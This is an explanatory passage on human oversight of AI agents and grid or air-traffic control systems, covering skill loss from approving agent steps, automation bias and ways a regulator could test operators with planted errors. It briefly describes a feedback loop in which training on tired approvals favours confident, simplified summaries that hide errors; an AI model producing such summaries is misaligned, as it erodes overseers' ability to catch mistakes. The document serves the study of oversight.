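Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. These agents carry out many steps towards a goal and ask a person to approve some of them. The person needs to know the task well, follow what the agent is doing and question its plans. Someone who approves work instead of doing it gets less practice at all of this, and people who are asked for approval frequently learn to stop reading the requests. The argument extends Bainbridge's point about process operators to AI agents.

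Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training can favour confident, simplified summaries, which make errors harder to spot. This could affect a language model that a company retrains on its operators' decisions, but not an optimiser that only calculates power flows.

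Their evidence comes largely from programmers, essay writers and chatbot users, and includes personal accounts, so it may not apply to licensed operators. Gaube and colleagues cite a study closer to safety-critical work, which suggests that doctors at several centres may lose skill at colonoscopy after using AI. The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed to any decline.

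Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. Control rooms offer some evidence of adaptation. UK controllers learned when to doubt their tools, but they still had to do much of the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays and explanations would solve only part of the problem, because no display cures fatigue and people need the skills that are fading to make sense of an explanation. They therefore also recommend changes to staffing and practice: regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, shared responsibility for long jobs, and no targets that reward quick approval. Their paper does not test these measures. One of their design ideas, having people record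 their own decision before seeing the AI's, brought no benefit in the heart-sound experiment.

Control rooms already have rules that regular practice could build on, such as the monthly hours UK air traffic controllers must work to stay qualified for a sector. If hours spent accepting an AI's instructions counted towards the total, the rule would no longer protect controllers' ability to work without the AI. Grid operators could practise in a simulator, which avoids the extra cost of running the real grid less efficiently.

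### What a regulator could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but needs a different kind of test to find out whether operators would press it at the right moment.

A regulator could require companies to plant wrong recommendations and count how many their operators catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving operators who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. Such tests are safest in a simulator or a replay of a past day, since a planted error on a live grid could do real damage.

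The test must also count sound recommendations that operators reject, or someone who rejected everything would score perfectly. Suppose operators review 100 sound recommendations and 20 wrong ones. With one display they reject 18 of the wrong ones and 30 of the sound ones, and with another they reject 17 wrong ones and five sound ones. If following sound advice gains 10 points and following wrong advice loses 90, operators score 520 with the first display and 680 with the second, even though they miss one more error with the second.

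Small tests can't prove that an operator is highly reliable. An operator who catches only 86% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 errors in a test. Operators may also be more alert in a test where one recommendation in six is wrong than on a normal shift, where errors are rare. Repeated tests would at least serve as training.

Companies could collect review times and override rates more cheaply, but both are hard to interpret. Operators may override less because they are tired or because the system has improved, and faster reviews may reflect experience. Comparing the time operators spend on planted errors with the time they spend on sound advice would be more informative, since people who notice an error tend to slow down, as they did in the Berlin experiments. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less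 useful once people work to improve their score.

A regulator could also give operators the same test with and without the tool meant to help them check AI recommendations, under a realistic time limit. If the tool doesn't help them catch more errors or accept more sound advice, the provider has little basis for claiming that it supports oversight.
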